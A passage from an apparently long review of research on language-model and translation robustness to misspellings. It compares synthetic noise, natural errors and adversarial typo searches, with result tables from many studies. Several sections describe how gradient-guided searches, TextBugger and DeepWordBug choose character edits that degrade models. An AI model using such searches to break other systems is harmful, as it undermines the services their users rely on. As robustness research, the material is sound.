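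Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge the overlap. They checked whether it reduced the share of test words missing from the training text, and found about the same share with natural errors as with clean text. This is not very reassuring, because it means the misspelled test words were about as familiar to the model as ordinary words are to a model trained on clean text.

The scores on clean text also suggest memorization. The model trained on natural errors did worse on correctly spelled French (28.77) than on misspelled French (36.00). The program had replaced every listed word with a misspelling, so the correct spellings rarely appeared in training. The model trained on keyboard typos scored 38.49 on clean text, even though every word in its training data had a typo. A common word would have appeared with many different typos, which made the typos harder to memorize one by one.

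Karpukhin and colleagues tested the objection by dividing their collection of natural errors into two parts, training on one and testing on the other. The results were very similar to those from training without noise, though they give no figures. They suggest that the natural errors may have been too uniform to teach the model anything general.

This control also suggests that a failure to transfer is poor evidence that two kinds of noise differ. The two parts came from the same collection, so they presumably contained the same kind of noise, but training on one still didn't help with the other.

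### Adding deletions and insertions

Karpukhin and colleagues had more success with the uniform generator described at the start, which mixes all four edit operations. It made new errors on each pass through the training text. They used natural errors only in the test. The table combines their published results with results at low noise rates that appear only in an earlier version of the paper.

| Source language | Words with a natural error | Clean training | Training with synthetic noise | Change |
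|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 |
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | +0.22 |
| German | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | +3.39 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | +10.85 |
| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 | +0.33 |
| French | 3.3% | 37.34 | 38.49 | +1.15 |
| French | 13.5% | 30.48 | 34.07 | +3.59 |
| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 | +7.95 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 | −0.39 |
| Czech | 1.6% | 26.63 | 26.51 | −0.12 |
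| Czech | 6.1% | 24.31 | 24.91 | +0.60 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 | +2.27 |

At the highest error rate in German, natural errors lowered the clean-trained model's score by 21.71 points, and training on synthetic noise recovered half of that loss (10.85 points). It recovered 28% in French and 21% in Czech. Memorized pairs can't explain these gains, because the noise generator would have produced the misspellings in the test only by coincidence.

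The gains are much smaller at realistic error rates, ranging from −0.12 to 1.15 points when 1.6 to 6.1% of words contain errors. A smaller gap between clean and noisy scores can also make this kind of training look more effective than it is. In the German result at 2.4%, the gap fell by 60%, from 1.47 to 0.58 points, but the noisy score rose by only 0.22 points. Most of the reduction came from a slightly lower score on clean text.

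Karpukhin and colleagues trained German models with one operation at a time, and then with each operation left out of the mix, to find out which operations mattered. The table shows BLEU at the highest rate of natural errors. Training on clean text gave 12.49, and training on the full mix gave 23.34.

| Operation | Used alone | Left out of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
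| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Leaving out deletions reduced the 10.85-point gain by 8.38 points, and leaving out insertions reduced it by 4.53. The single operations look weak partly because each was applied to only 10% of words, while the full mix changed 40%. But the amount of noise can't explain the difference between operations, since leaving out swaps barely reduced the gain.

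This explains much of the apparent conflict between the two papers. Belinkov and Bisk's programs only moved or replaced letters, so the length of a word never changed. Karpukhin and colleagues also found little or no benefit from substitutions alone or swaps alone. They suggest deletions and insertions help because changing the distances between letters forces the part of the model that processes letters to depend less on exact positions.

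The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Karpukhin and colleagues never trained on a mix of only substitutions and swaps. They also used a newer type of network, left most training words clean and kept changing the errors, whereas Belinkov and Bisk made one fixed noisy copy for each kind of noise. Any of these differences could have contributed.

How much an operation helped in training didn't depend only on how often people make that error. In German, single deletions made up 16.6% of the natural errors and single insertions 26.5%, yet training on deletions helped more than training on insertions. In Czech, 41.7% of the errors were single substitutions, but training on the full mix of operations recovered only a fifth of the loss. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that random substitutions imitate the real ones badly. A Czech learner who confuses "z" and "s" makes a substitution that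 a uniform generator seldom produces.

### Text that people wrote themselves

A program had taken all of these natural errors from lists and inserted them into clean sentences. On MTNT, the collection of Reddit comments, the same training had no clear effect. BLEU fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English.

Karpukhin and colleagues call this a preliminary finding and attribute it mainly to features of Reddit text that have little to do with spelling. The low rate of misspellings alone may explain it. Peters and Martins cite an estimate that 2.18% of the English words in MTNT are misspelled. When errors were inserted at similar rates, training on synthetic noise changed scores by at most about a point, so a test on ordinary Reddit comments could easily miss a real improvement in handling typos.

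Peters and Martins fine-tuned two translation systems, training the finished models a little further on MTNT's training sentences. This raised the score of the smaller system, OPUS, from 77.51 to 79.37 COMET points when translating from English into French. But the sentences, which came from Reddit, taught it vocabulary and style along with misspellings, so the gain doesn't measure robustness to typing errors.

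Náplava and colleagues ran a clearer test on the 2,223 Czech sentences that people had typed into reverso.net. They compared a translation model trained on clean text with one trained on a mixture of clean text and text with errors added by KaziText, their noise model fitted to corrected writing. They also tried running the sentences through a correction program before the clean-trained model translated them.

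| System | Sentences as typed | Sentences corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Training with fitted noise | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Correction program, then clean-trained model | 44.1 | 50.4 |

Noise training recovered 3.7 of the 7.6 points lost to the users' errors, or 49%, and lowered the score on corrected text by 0.4 points. The correction program recovered only 0.8 points. KaziText's error statistics came from other texts, so the model couldn't have memorized misspellings from the reverso.net sentences. This is the strongest evidence among the translation results that artificial errors can prepare a model for the errors people make.

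This result doesn't show that the errors had to be realistic, because Náplava and colleagues didn't train a third model on uniform noise, and such a model might have done just as well. The recovered share is more than twice the 21% that Karpukhin and colleagues achieved in Czech with random edits, but the two studies used different models, amounts of training data and test errors. KaziText also adds errors in accents, punctuation and grammar, and any of these could account for part of the gain. When Kuznetsov and Urdiales compared realistic errors with uniform noise for training spelling correctors, realistic errors had only a small advantage on collections from other sources.

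The amount of training noise also matters. In a separate experiment on grammatical analysis of Czech, Náplava and colleagues varied the share of errors in the training text and got the best results when it was close to the share in the test text. Although the test errors were simulated, the result suggests that a model trained on very noisy text may work less well for users who make few mistakes.

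### From translation systems to language models

In these earlier experiments, researchers trained translation systems from scratch, so they could choose the kinds of noise in the training data. Current language models are first trained on a huge amount of web text that already contains misspellings. Peters and Martins found that large models were far more robust than the small OPUS systems, even though none of the open large models used training methods designed for noise. In 2024 they still described it as an open question whether training on synthetic noise helps with natural errors, because earlier studies disagreed.

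Zhao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which further trains a model on examples of requests and good answers, improved scores on clean text but could make models more vulnerable to simulated typos. An obvious remedy is to add misspelled requests to the examples.

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tried this with Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They varied the share of altered instructions from none to all of the training set, which had about 123,000 instructions. They used six kinds of alteration. One put simple typos in a quarter of the words, and the others deleted, inserted, replaced or reordered words.

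The gains were mostly small for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. When every test instruction was altered, Qwen 7B scored 68.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after tuning on clean instructions and 69.2% after tuning on altered ones. The corresponding scores for Llama 8B were 60.7% and 61.2%. Qwen 7B gained more on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where it scored 50.6% after clean tuning and 54.8% after tuning with half of the instructions altered. But it had scored 54.9% before any tuning, so the altered instructions only prevented the drop caused by clean tuning. The tests mixed all six alterations and included no recorded errors, so the effect on real typos is unknown.

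Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how much character noise changes a language model's probabilities for the next token, on a scale from 0 (no change) to about 0.69. They trained several models further on noisy text, which lowered the average change from 0.30 to 0.17 when each character had a 10% chance of being replaced by a program. At that rate, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one wrong character (1 − 0.9⁵), far more than people produce.

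Some of this improvement carried over to tasks. After noise training, Qwen2.5-7B was up to 19% more accurate at judging whether film reviews were positive at the highest noise setting, and it lost no accuracy on clean text. But the models differed more in their responses to character noise, with the spread between them rising from 4.9% to about 12%. The benefit therefore depends on the model, and noise training could change how models rank on a typo test. Tao and colleagues also used only synthetic noise.

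### Newer tests on real text

In *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024) trained a model on entirely artificial noise and tested it on text that people had written. The model, RoLASER, is a new version of LASER, a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They trained RoLASER to give a noisy sentence the same numbers that LASER gives the clean one. The training noise included keyboard typos, common misspellings, abbreviations and slang.

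For the test, each program had to match noisy sentences to their cleaned versions. The table shows the share that it matched wrongly.

| Noisy sentences | LASER | RoLASER | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.10% | 0.05% | 2.0 times |
| Reddit | 4.06% | 2.34% | 1.7 times |
| Artificial mixture | 13.17% | 1.22% | 10.8 times |

The error reductions on artificial and real noise aren't comparable, although the first was about six times as large. The artificial test was harder because its candidates included near-copies with changed names, numbers or causes. The Twitter result is weak evidence, since the fall from 0.10% to 0.05% means one mistake instead of two among 1,967 sentences. The Reddit result is more solid, with 45 mistakes instead of 78 among 1,922 sentences.

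Even the Reddit result can't be credited to noise training alone, because RoLASER also differs from LASER in design, has more than twice as many parameters, and started from another pretrained model. A copy of RoLASER trained only on clean sentences would have shown how much the noise contributed, but Nishimwe and colleagues compare RoLASER only with LASER and with a version that reads characters. The Reddit sentences also contain abbreviations such as "idk", which the training deliberately covered, so fewer mistakes don't necessarily mean better handling of typos.

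In *KeySense*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a tablet keyboard that lets people rest all ten fingers on the screen. Resting fingers add unwanted letters, so a small language model works out the intended word. They trained the model on artificial misspellings based on statistics from typing logs, and tested it both with real typists and on an artificial test set. On the artificial set, it found the right word in 84.8% of cases, compared with 75.7% and 79.3% for two older methods.

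Twelve people then typed with it. In the last session they reached 28.3 words per minute, compared with 26.2 on an ordinary touchscreen keyboard. The artificial training was evidently good enough to make the keyboard usable. The study doesn't measure transfer, though, because the two keyboards require different ways of typing, and nobody typed with a version of the model trained on other errors. Decoding one word at a time is also a very different task from answering a misspelled question, as a chatbot does.

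### Transfer, similarity and evaluation

Training on one kind of noise can help with another even when the two don't look alike. Noise can discourage a model from relying too heavily on exact details of its training text, an effect called regularization. Alajrami and colleagues give this as a reason to expect benefits from noisy instructions, and it would also explain why random deletions prepared the German translation model for errors that were mostly of other kinds. Successful transfer shows that there is a shared weakness that training can reduce, but not that the noise generator produces the errors people make, or produces them in the right proportions.

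Transfer also doesn't show whether a synthetic test correctly estimates the loss from natural errors. Suppose a model loses 20 points to random typos and 10 to natural errors, and training on random typos halves both losses. The training helps proportionally as much with natural errors as with random typos, but the random test overstates the damage from natural errors by a factor of two both before and after training.

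A test with synthetic noise can overstate the harm from natural errors before a model is trained on that noise and understate it afterward. Before training on keyboard errors, Belinkov and Bisk's French model lost more points to those errors than to natural ones. After training, it did slightly better on keyboard errors than on clean text, but natural errors still lowered its score by 21.6 points. A public benchmark of simulated typos could likewise understate the harm to a current chatbot if its developer had trained it on similar typos.

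A fairly small experiment would settle most of this for current models. A researcher could fine-tune three copies of an open model on the same examples, one with clean text, one with uniform noise and one with noise fitted to human errors. All three would then translate the Czech sentences from reverso.net, both as typed and as corrected. Comparing the first two copies would show whether uniform noise helps with real users' errors, and comparing the last two would show whether noise fitted to human errors helps more.

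## Adversarial edits compared with random edits and human errors

The noise programs compared so far choose edits without using the model under test, whereas an adversarial search keeps the edits that lower the model's score the most. The resulting score therefore measures something different from a score under those programs, although each edit may look like an ordinary typo.

### The average loss and the largest loss

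Suppose a test allows a fixed set of edits to each question, such as any single edit to one word. This limit is called the budget. Random noise and an adversarial test use the same set in different ways:

accuracy under random noise = average chance of a correct answer after an edit drawn at random

worst-case accuracy = share of questions the model answers correctly after every allowed edit

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, point out that a search normally gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because it may miss an edit that would have broken the answer. Checking every edit is seldom possible. Their budget allows one edit in every word, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. Counting the unchanged spellings, "the movie was miserable" then has 78 versions of "the", 182 of "movie", 78 of "was" and 390 of "miserable":

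78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320

Even a crude search can turn a small average loss into a large one. If a random typo has a 2% chance of making a correct answer wrong, the chance that at least one of 50 independent typos does so is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If one random typo makes 2% of a model's correct answers wrong, someone who tries 50 typos on each question and keeps the most damaging one could make 64% of them wrong.

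That calculation assumes every question is equally likely to fail. The same 2% average could come from 4% of questions that fail half the time and 96% that never fail, in which case 50 tries would break only about 4% of the answers. A random test that reports only the average doesn't show how failures are spread across questions. The calculation also assumes that tries are independent, but two typos in the same word often have similar effects.

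### How a search selects edits

A program with access to a model's internal values can calculate a gradient, which estimates how much each possible change to the input would increase the model's error. The program then tests the changes with the largest estimated increases. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) compared these estimates with the actual increase in error after changing one letter in every word of German sentences. The correlation was 0.61, so the estimates are useful but far from exact.

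Without that access, a program has to change the text, query the model and observe how the output changes. Programs of both kinds often choose several edits one at a time, keeping the most harmful edit and then looking for the next, which can miss a more harmful combination.

Researchers limit the edits to keep the text readable. Many leave the first and last letters of each word unchanged, because studies of reading suggest that people can still read a word when its inner letters are jumbled. Ebrahimi and colleagues also rejected edits that produced another known word, since a system that translates the new word correctly has made no mistake.

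Choosing edits adversarially matters little when a very large number of edits is allowed, because random edits already corrupt the text badly. Ebrahimi and colleagues edited every word of a text before a program translated it into English. With French substitutions, chosen edits lowered the BLEU score to 4.27 and random ones to 6.98, but with French insertions the scores were 4.74 and 4.85. In German and Czech, random swaps did slightly more damage than chosen ones.

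### One chosen letter in a film review

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tested how well programs could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For each review, they tried single edits until one changed the program's answer. They edited only the inside of words and skipped common function words and words of fewer than four letters.

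The best program used BERT, a language model from 2018. The table shows its accuracy when each kind of edit is allowed, and how many different strings that kind can produce from the word "triumph".

| Edits allowed | Possible results for "triumph" | Accuracy after one chosen edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% |
| Swapped letters | 4 | 64.1% |
| Missing letter | 5 | 59.2% |
| Neighbouring key | 17 | 54.3% |
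| Extra letter | 151 | 46.2% |
| Any of these | 177 | 45.8% |

Accuracy fell further as the number of options grew. Pruthi and colleagues also found that programs that read letters or pieces of words were easier to fool than programs that read whole words, and they offer the same explanation. A whole-word program treats most misspellings as the same unknown word, so the search has fewer distinct inputs to try.

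BERT's accuracy fell to 24.6% with two adversarially chosen edits. The edits rarely changed the meaning: a human reader found that 48 of 50 edited reviews the classifier got wrong still conveyed the original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unedited reviews. But Pruthi and colleagues didn't measure the classifier's accuracy after one random edit, so their results don't show how much of the drop came from choosing the edits adversarially.

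Training BERT on reviews with random edits did not protect it against adversarial edits, and its accuracy after one such edit was 41.0%. Accuracy rose to 75.0% when a separate program, also trained on random errors but with the task of restoring the original words, corrected misspellings before BERT processed the text.

Jones and colleagues tested BERT on six tasks, allowing an edit in every word. Its average accuracy fell from 86.2% to 6.6%, and its true worst-case accuracy may be lower.

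Their own system shows how much a search for damaging edits can miss. It replaces each group of similar spellings with a single code before classifying a text, which leaves few enough distinct inputs to check nearly all of them. The system scored 76.1% on clean text, 73.4% against a search and 71.3% in the true worst case, so the search found a loss of 2.7 points when the largest possible loss was 4.8.

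### Chosen and random typos in reasoning questions

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) included a random control in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*. They allowed neighbouring-key errors, doubled letters, missing letters and extra spaces. Their program used gradients to find influential words, made a batch of typos in them, and kept the typo that most increased the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." It then repeated this on the edited question.

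Mistral-7B, an open model, solved 43.7% of a set of school mathematics problems when they contained no typos. Its accuracy fell to 38.6% after one adversarial edit, 27.1% after four and 19.2% after eight. For the control, another program made the same kinds of typo in randomly chosen words and letters. The table compares four adversarial edits with four random ones on the mathematics problems and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

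| Model and test | Clean | Four random edits | Four chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 43.7% | 39.2% | 27.1% |
| Mistral-7B, BBH | 50.0% | 48.4% | 39.1% |
| Gemma-7B, mathematics | 39.9% | 40.3% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-7B, BBH | 42.4% | 41.2% | 33.5% |
| Vicuna-33B, mathematics | 38.2% | 37.4% | 26.4% |
| Vicuna-33B, BBH | 52.1% | 52.2% | 42.5% |

On average, random edits lowered scores by 1.3 points, while edits chosen by the search lowered them by 11.3. A test with four random typos would have made Gemma and Vicuna seem almost unaffected by typos. The search chose both which words to edit and which typos to make, so the comparison can't show which choice mattered more.

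The edits in the Vicuna rows were selected using Mistral's responses, yet they lowered Vicuna's performance about as much as that of the other models. They may have changed words that any model needs, or they may have made some questions unanswerable. Results for GPT-4 suggest that unanswerable questions account for only part of the loss. On 100 of the mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 88% to 84% with four edits and 81% with eight. If the typos had destroyed essential information in many questions, GPT-4's accuracy should have fallen further.

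A seven-point loss is too large to support Gan and colleagues' conclusion that typos have a negligible influence on models with human-like comprehension, though 100 problems are too few to measure the loss precisely. Even random noise still lowers the scores of later models. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to keyboard noise in its thinking mode, 1.6 times as much as with reasoning turned off.

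### Chosen typos in instructions

In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for edits to the instruction that would lower scores, and left the test items unchanged. The same instruction applies to every item in a test, so one such edit can lower the score on all of them. The study covered 13 datasets, and two of its seven methods, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, edited characters.

These two methods reduced performance by an average of 21% and 17% of the clean score. Methods that replaced whole words caused larger reductions, of 31% and 33%. The losses varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 to 30 percentage points for the character methods. Across all seven methods, adding three worked examples to the instruction cut the average loss from about 33% to 21%. Some of the loss therefore probably came from models misunderstanding the task or the answer format, which the examples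 clarified.

*PromptRobust* has no control with random edits. It especially needs one because the researchers wrote ten instructions of each type and attacked the three that scored best. Some of those three probably did well partly by luck, so even a harmless change of wording could have lowered their scores.

Gan and colleagues tested the DeepWordBug method under the study's earlier name, PromptBench. It barely changed accuracy. Mistral's score on BBH, for example, stayed at 50.0%. Their prompts contained worked examples, which may have made the instruction less important.

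The edited instructions also transferred poorly between models. TextBugger edits selected against T5-large, a small Google model, reduced ChatGPT's performance by only 4%, and DeepWordBug edits did not reduce it at all. GPT-4 was tested only on instructions selected against ChatGPT, so a direct search may have found a larger loss than its 8% average across all methods.

### Chosen and random replacements at the same positions

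A fairer control would edit the same places in the text and vary only the replacement. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with tokens in *How Perturbations Propagate*, using 300 Wikipedia passages and six small models (four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5).

Their program worked as follows:

1. It picked 5% or 30% of the token positions at random.
2. At each position, it used the gradient to shortlist the 50 replacement tokens likely to increase the model's loss most.
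3. It tried them one by one and kept the most harmful, or left the original token if none increased the loss.
4. For the control, it put a random token from the vocabulary in every position where it had made a replacement.

The loss is the average negative log-probability per token, so it is higher when the model predicts the text less well. GPT-2's loss on clean text was 3.92. The table shows the loss for three of the models.

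| Model | Random, 5% | Chosen, 5% | Random, 30% | Chosen, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

Editing chosen tokens did more harm than editing random ones in all six models at both rates. It also changed the models' output more. At the 5% rate, the normalized edit distance between GPT-2's output before and after the edits was 0.25 with chosen tokens and 0.18 with random ones.

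At 5%, chosen tokens raised GPT-2's loss by 1.46 and random ones by 0.89, a ratio of 1.6. This is far below the ninefold difference in Gan and colleagues' experiment, where the search could also choose which words to edit. Choosing important words may account for much of that difference, but Gan and colleagues measured accuracy rather than loss, so the ratios aren't directly comparable.

Much of the advantage came from trying many candidates. At the 30% rate, GPT-2's loss was 11.65 when Chan and colleagues used a shortlist of 100 candidate tokens. With a shortlist of one, it was 8.91, not much above the 8.52 for random tokens. The number of accepted edits may have differed between these runs, but the results fit the earlier calculation about repeated tries.

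None of these edits are typos. A replacement can be any token in the vocabulary, so "train" could become an unrelated word or a fragment that nobody would type by mistake. The loss also appears to be calculated on the edited text. If so, part of the increase reflects how improbable the new tokens are, not how much they disrupt the model's predictions of the other tokens.

The study tested keyboard typos separately. At a rate of 5% of characters, they raised GPT-2's loss to 5.91, more than the chosen tokens did. But that rate would affect about 23% of five-letter words (1 − 0.95⁵), so the result doesn't show that random typos are worse than adversarial edits.

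None of these studies included the matched comparison with letter edits. The ranking test proposed earlier puts synthetic errors in the same words that people had mistyped. Adding a version with the most harmful edits a search can find could provide this comparison.

### How natural the selected edits are

Adversarial searches tend to edit words that matter to the answer. In Gan and colleagues' benchmark, 48.9% of the edited words were nouns, 16.7% verbs and 14.9% adjectives. In the mathematics problems, the edits fell unusually often on words such as "many", "much", "two", "each" and "total". People are more likely to misspell long or rare words, as the exam essays described earlier showed.

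The most frequent edit in the benchmark was an extra space. Gan and colleagues describe this as hitting the space bar more than once between words, but in some of their examples the space falls inside a word, as in "object ve" for "objective". People only occasionally split words by accident. Another example changes the answer choice "Time-bound" to "Tie-bound", a real-word error that could mislead a human reader too.

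*PromptRobust* and Gan and colleagues both present their edits as plausible user errors. That claim can be tested by looking for the same misspellings in text people have written, as Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) did for offensive words in *Perturbations in the Wild*. They used TextBugger to generate 244 misspellings of five such words, and at least 50 Reddit commenters had used 51.6% of them. For a list of over 3,000 words, only 7.1% of about 152,000 generated misspellings appeared in 34 million comments on news sites.

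The second figure doesn't necessarily mean that the edits are unusually artificial. People commonly write only a few of the possible misspellings of a word, so random typos might do no better, but Le and colleagues didn't count them for comparison. Offensive words are also a special case because people often misspell them on purpose.

Human ratings of edited text depend heavily on what the evaluators are asked. Five evaluators judged whether 100 of *PromptRobust*'s edited prompts had kept their meaning, and the study reports that at least 85% were acceptable. The evaluators were not asked whether a person might have typed the text. One prompt they accepted contains "Lool" for "tool", "deciRe" for "decide" and "grammXatically" for "grammatically". The intended words are easy to recognize, but few people accidentally type a capital letter in the middle of a word. Zhao and colleagues did ask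 directly about naturalness when they tested MulTypo.

Le and colleagues showed people pairs of edited comments, one with TextBugger's misspellings and one with misspellings collected from the web, and asked which was more likely to have been written by a person. Participants chose the collected misspellings significantly more often. They found "faiilure" more believable than "faioure", for example, and some said they relied on what they had seen on Reddit or YouTube.

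### Misspellings that people choose

Le and colleagues collected more than 600,000 misspellings from 18 million sentences. Their program grouped words that sound alike and kept those within a small edit distance of each other. The results include "republikan", "diiirty" and "Hi-Larious", which the writers almost certainly misspelled on purpose.

Deliberate misspellings fall between natural errors and adversarial edits. People sometimes use them to get past a filter, but they seldom search for spellings that fool a particular model. Sperduti and Moreo note that a deliberate spelling can also express group identity or represent a dialect, which is why sociolinguists prefer the term "spelling variation".

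The program can't tell whether a misspelling was deliberate, so its collection also contains accidents. "Stuupid" could be a joke or a key pressed twice. The source texts include hateful comments and sensitive search queries, selected because they were likely to contain altered spellings. The collection is therefore good evidence that people write these forms, but it doesn't show how often they would appear in ordinary questions to a chatbot. A test of everyday typing should score these forms separately from typos.

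### Rare failures and ordinary use

The case for adversarial testing is strongest where a rare failure would do serious harm. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a 2017 case in which Facebook's system mistranslated an Arabic phrase meaning "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. The system had confused two words that differ by one character, although nobody had tampered with the input. A random test might never produce such an error, and if it did, one bad sentence would hardly change the average score. An adversarial search is much better at finding such weaknesses so that developers can fix them.

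A true worst-case score also guarantees a minimum accuracy. Jones and colleagues' system keeps an average accuracy of at least 71.3% as long as the errors stay within the budget, no matter who makes them. Many human errors fall outside the budget, including wrong first letters, most changes in spacing and misspellings such as "nacherly" for "naturally". The system also scores 10.1 points lower than ordinary BERT on clean text. For users who make few mistakes, ordinary BERT would probably give more correct answers, despite its far worse adversarial score.

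An adversarial score is a poor measure of how often users would meet a failure. In Pruthi and colleagues' test, one chosen edit per review lowered BERT's accuracy by 44.5 points. If each review had ten words like "triumph", about 1,770 edits would be possible. The adversarial score would be the same whether one of those edits or all of them caused a failure in each vulnerable review. But if a typist made one of the edits at random in each review, accuracy would fall by about 0.03 points in the first case and 44.5 in the second.

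Limiting a search to plausible typos doesn't solve this problem. Even if people make every edit on the list, selecting the most harmful one for each question produces a set of errors that no group of users would make. To estimate the failure rate for real users, a researcher would need to weight each edit by how often people make it:

failure rate = sum over all errors of (chance that a person makes the error × chance that the model then fails)

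For single edits in short questions, a program could test every edit on the list instead of stopping at the first failure. It could then weight the edits by counts of surviving errors.
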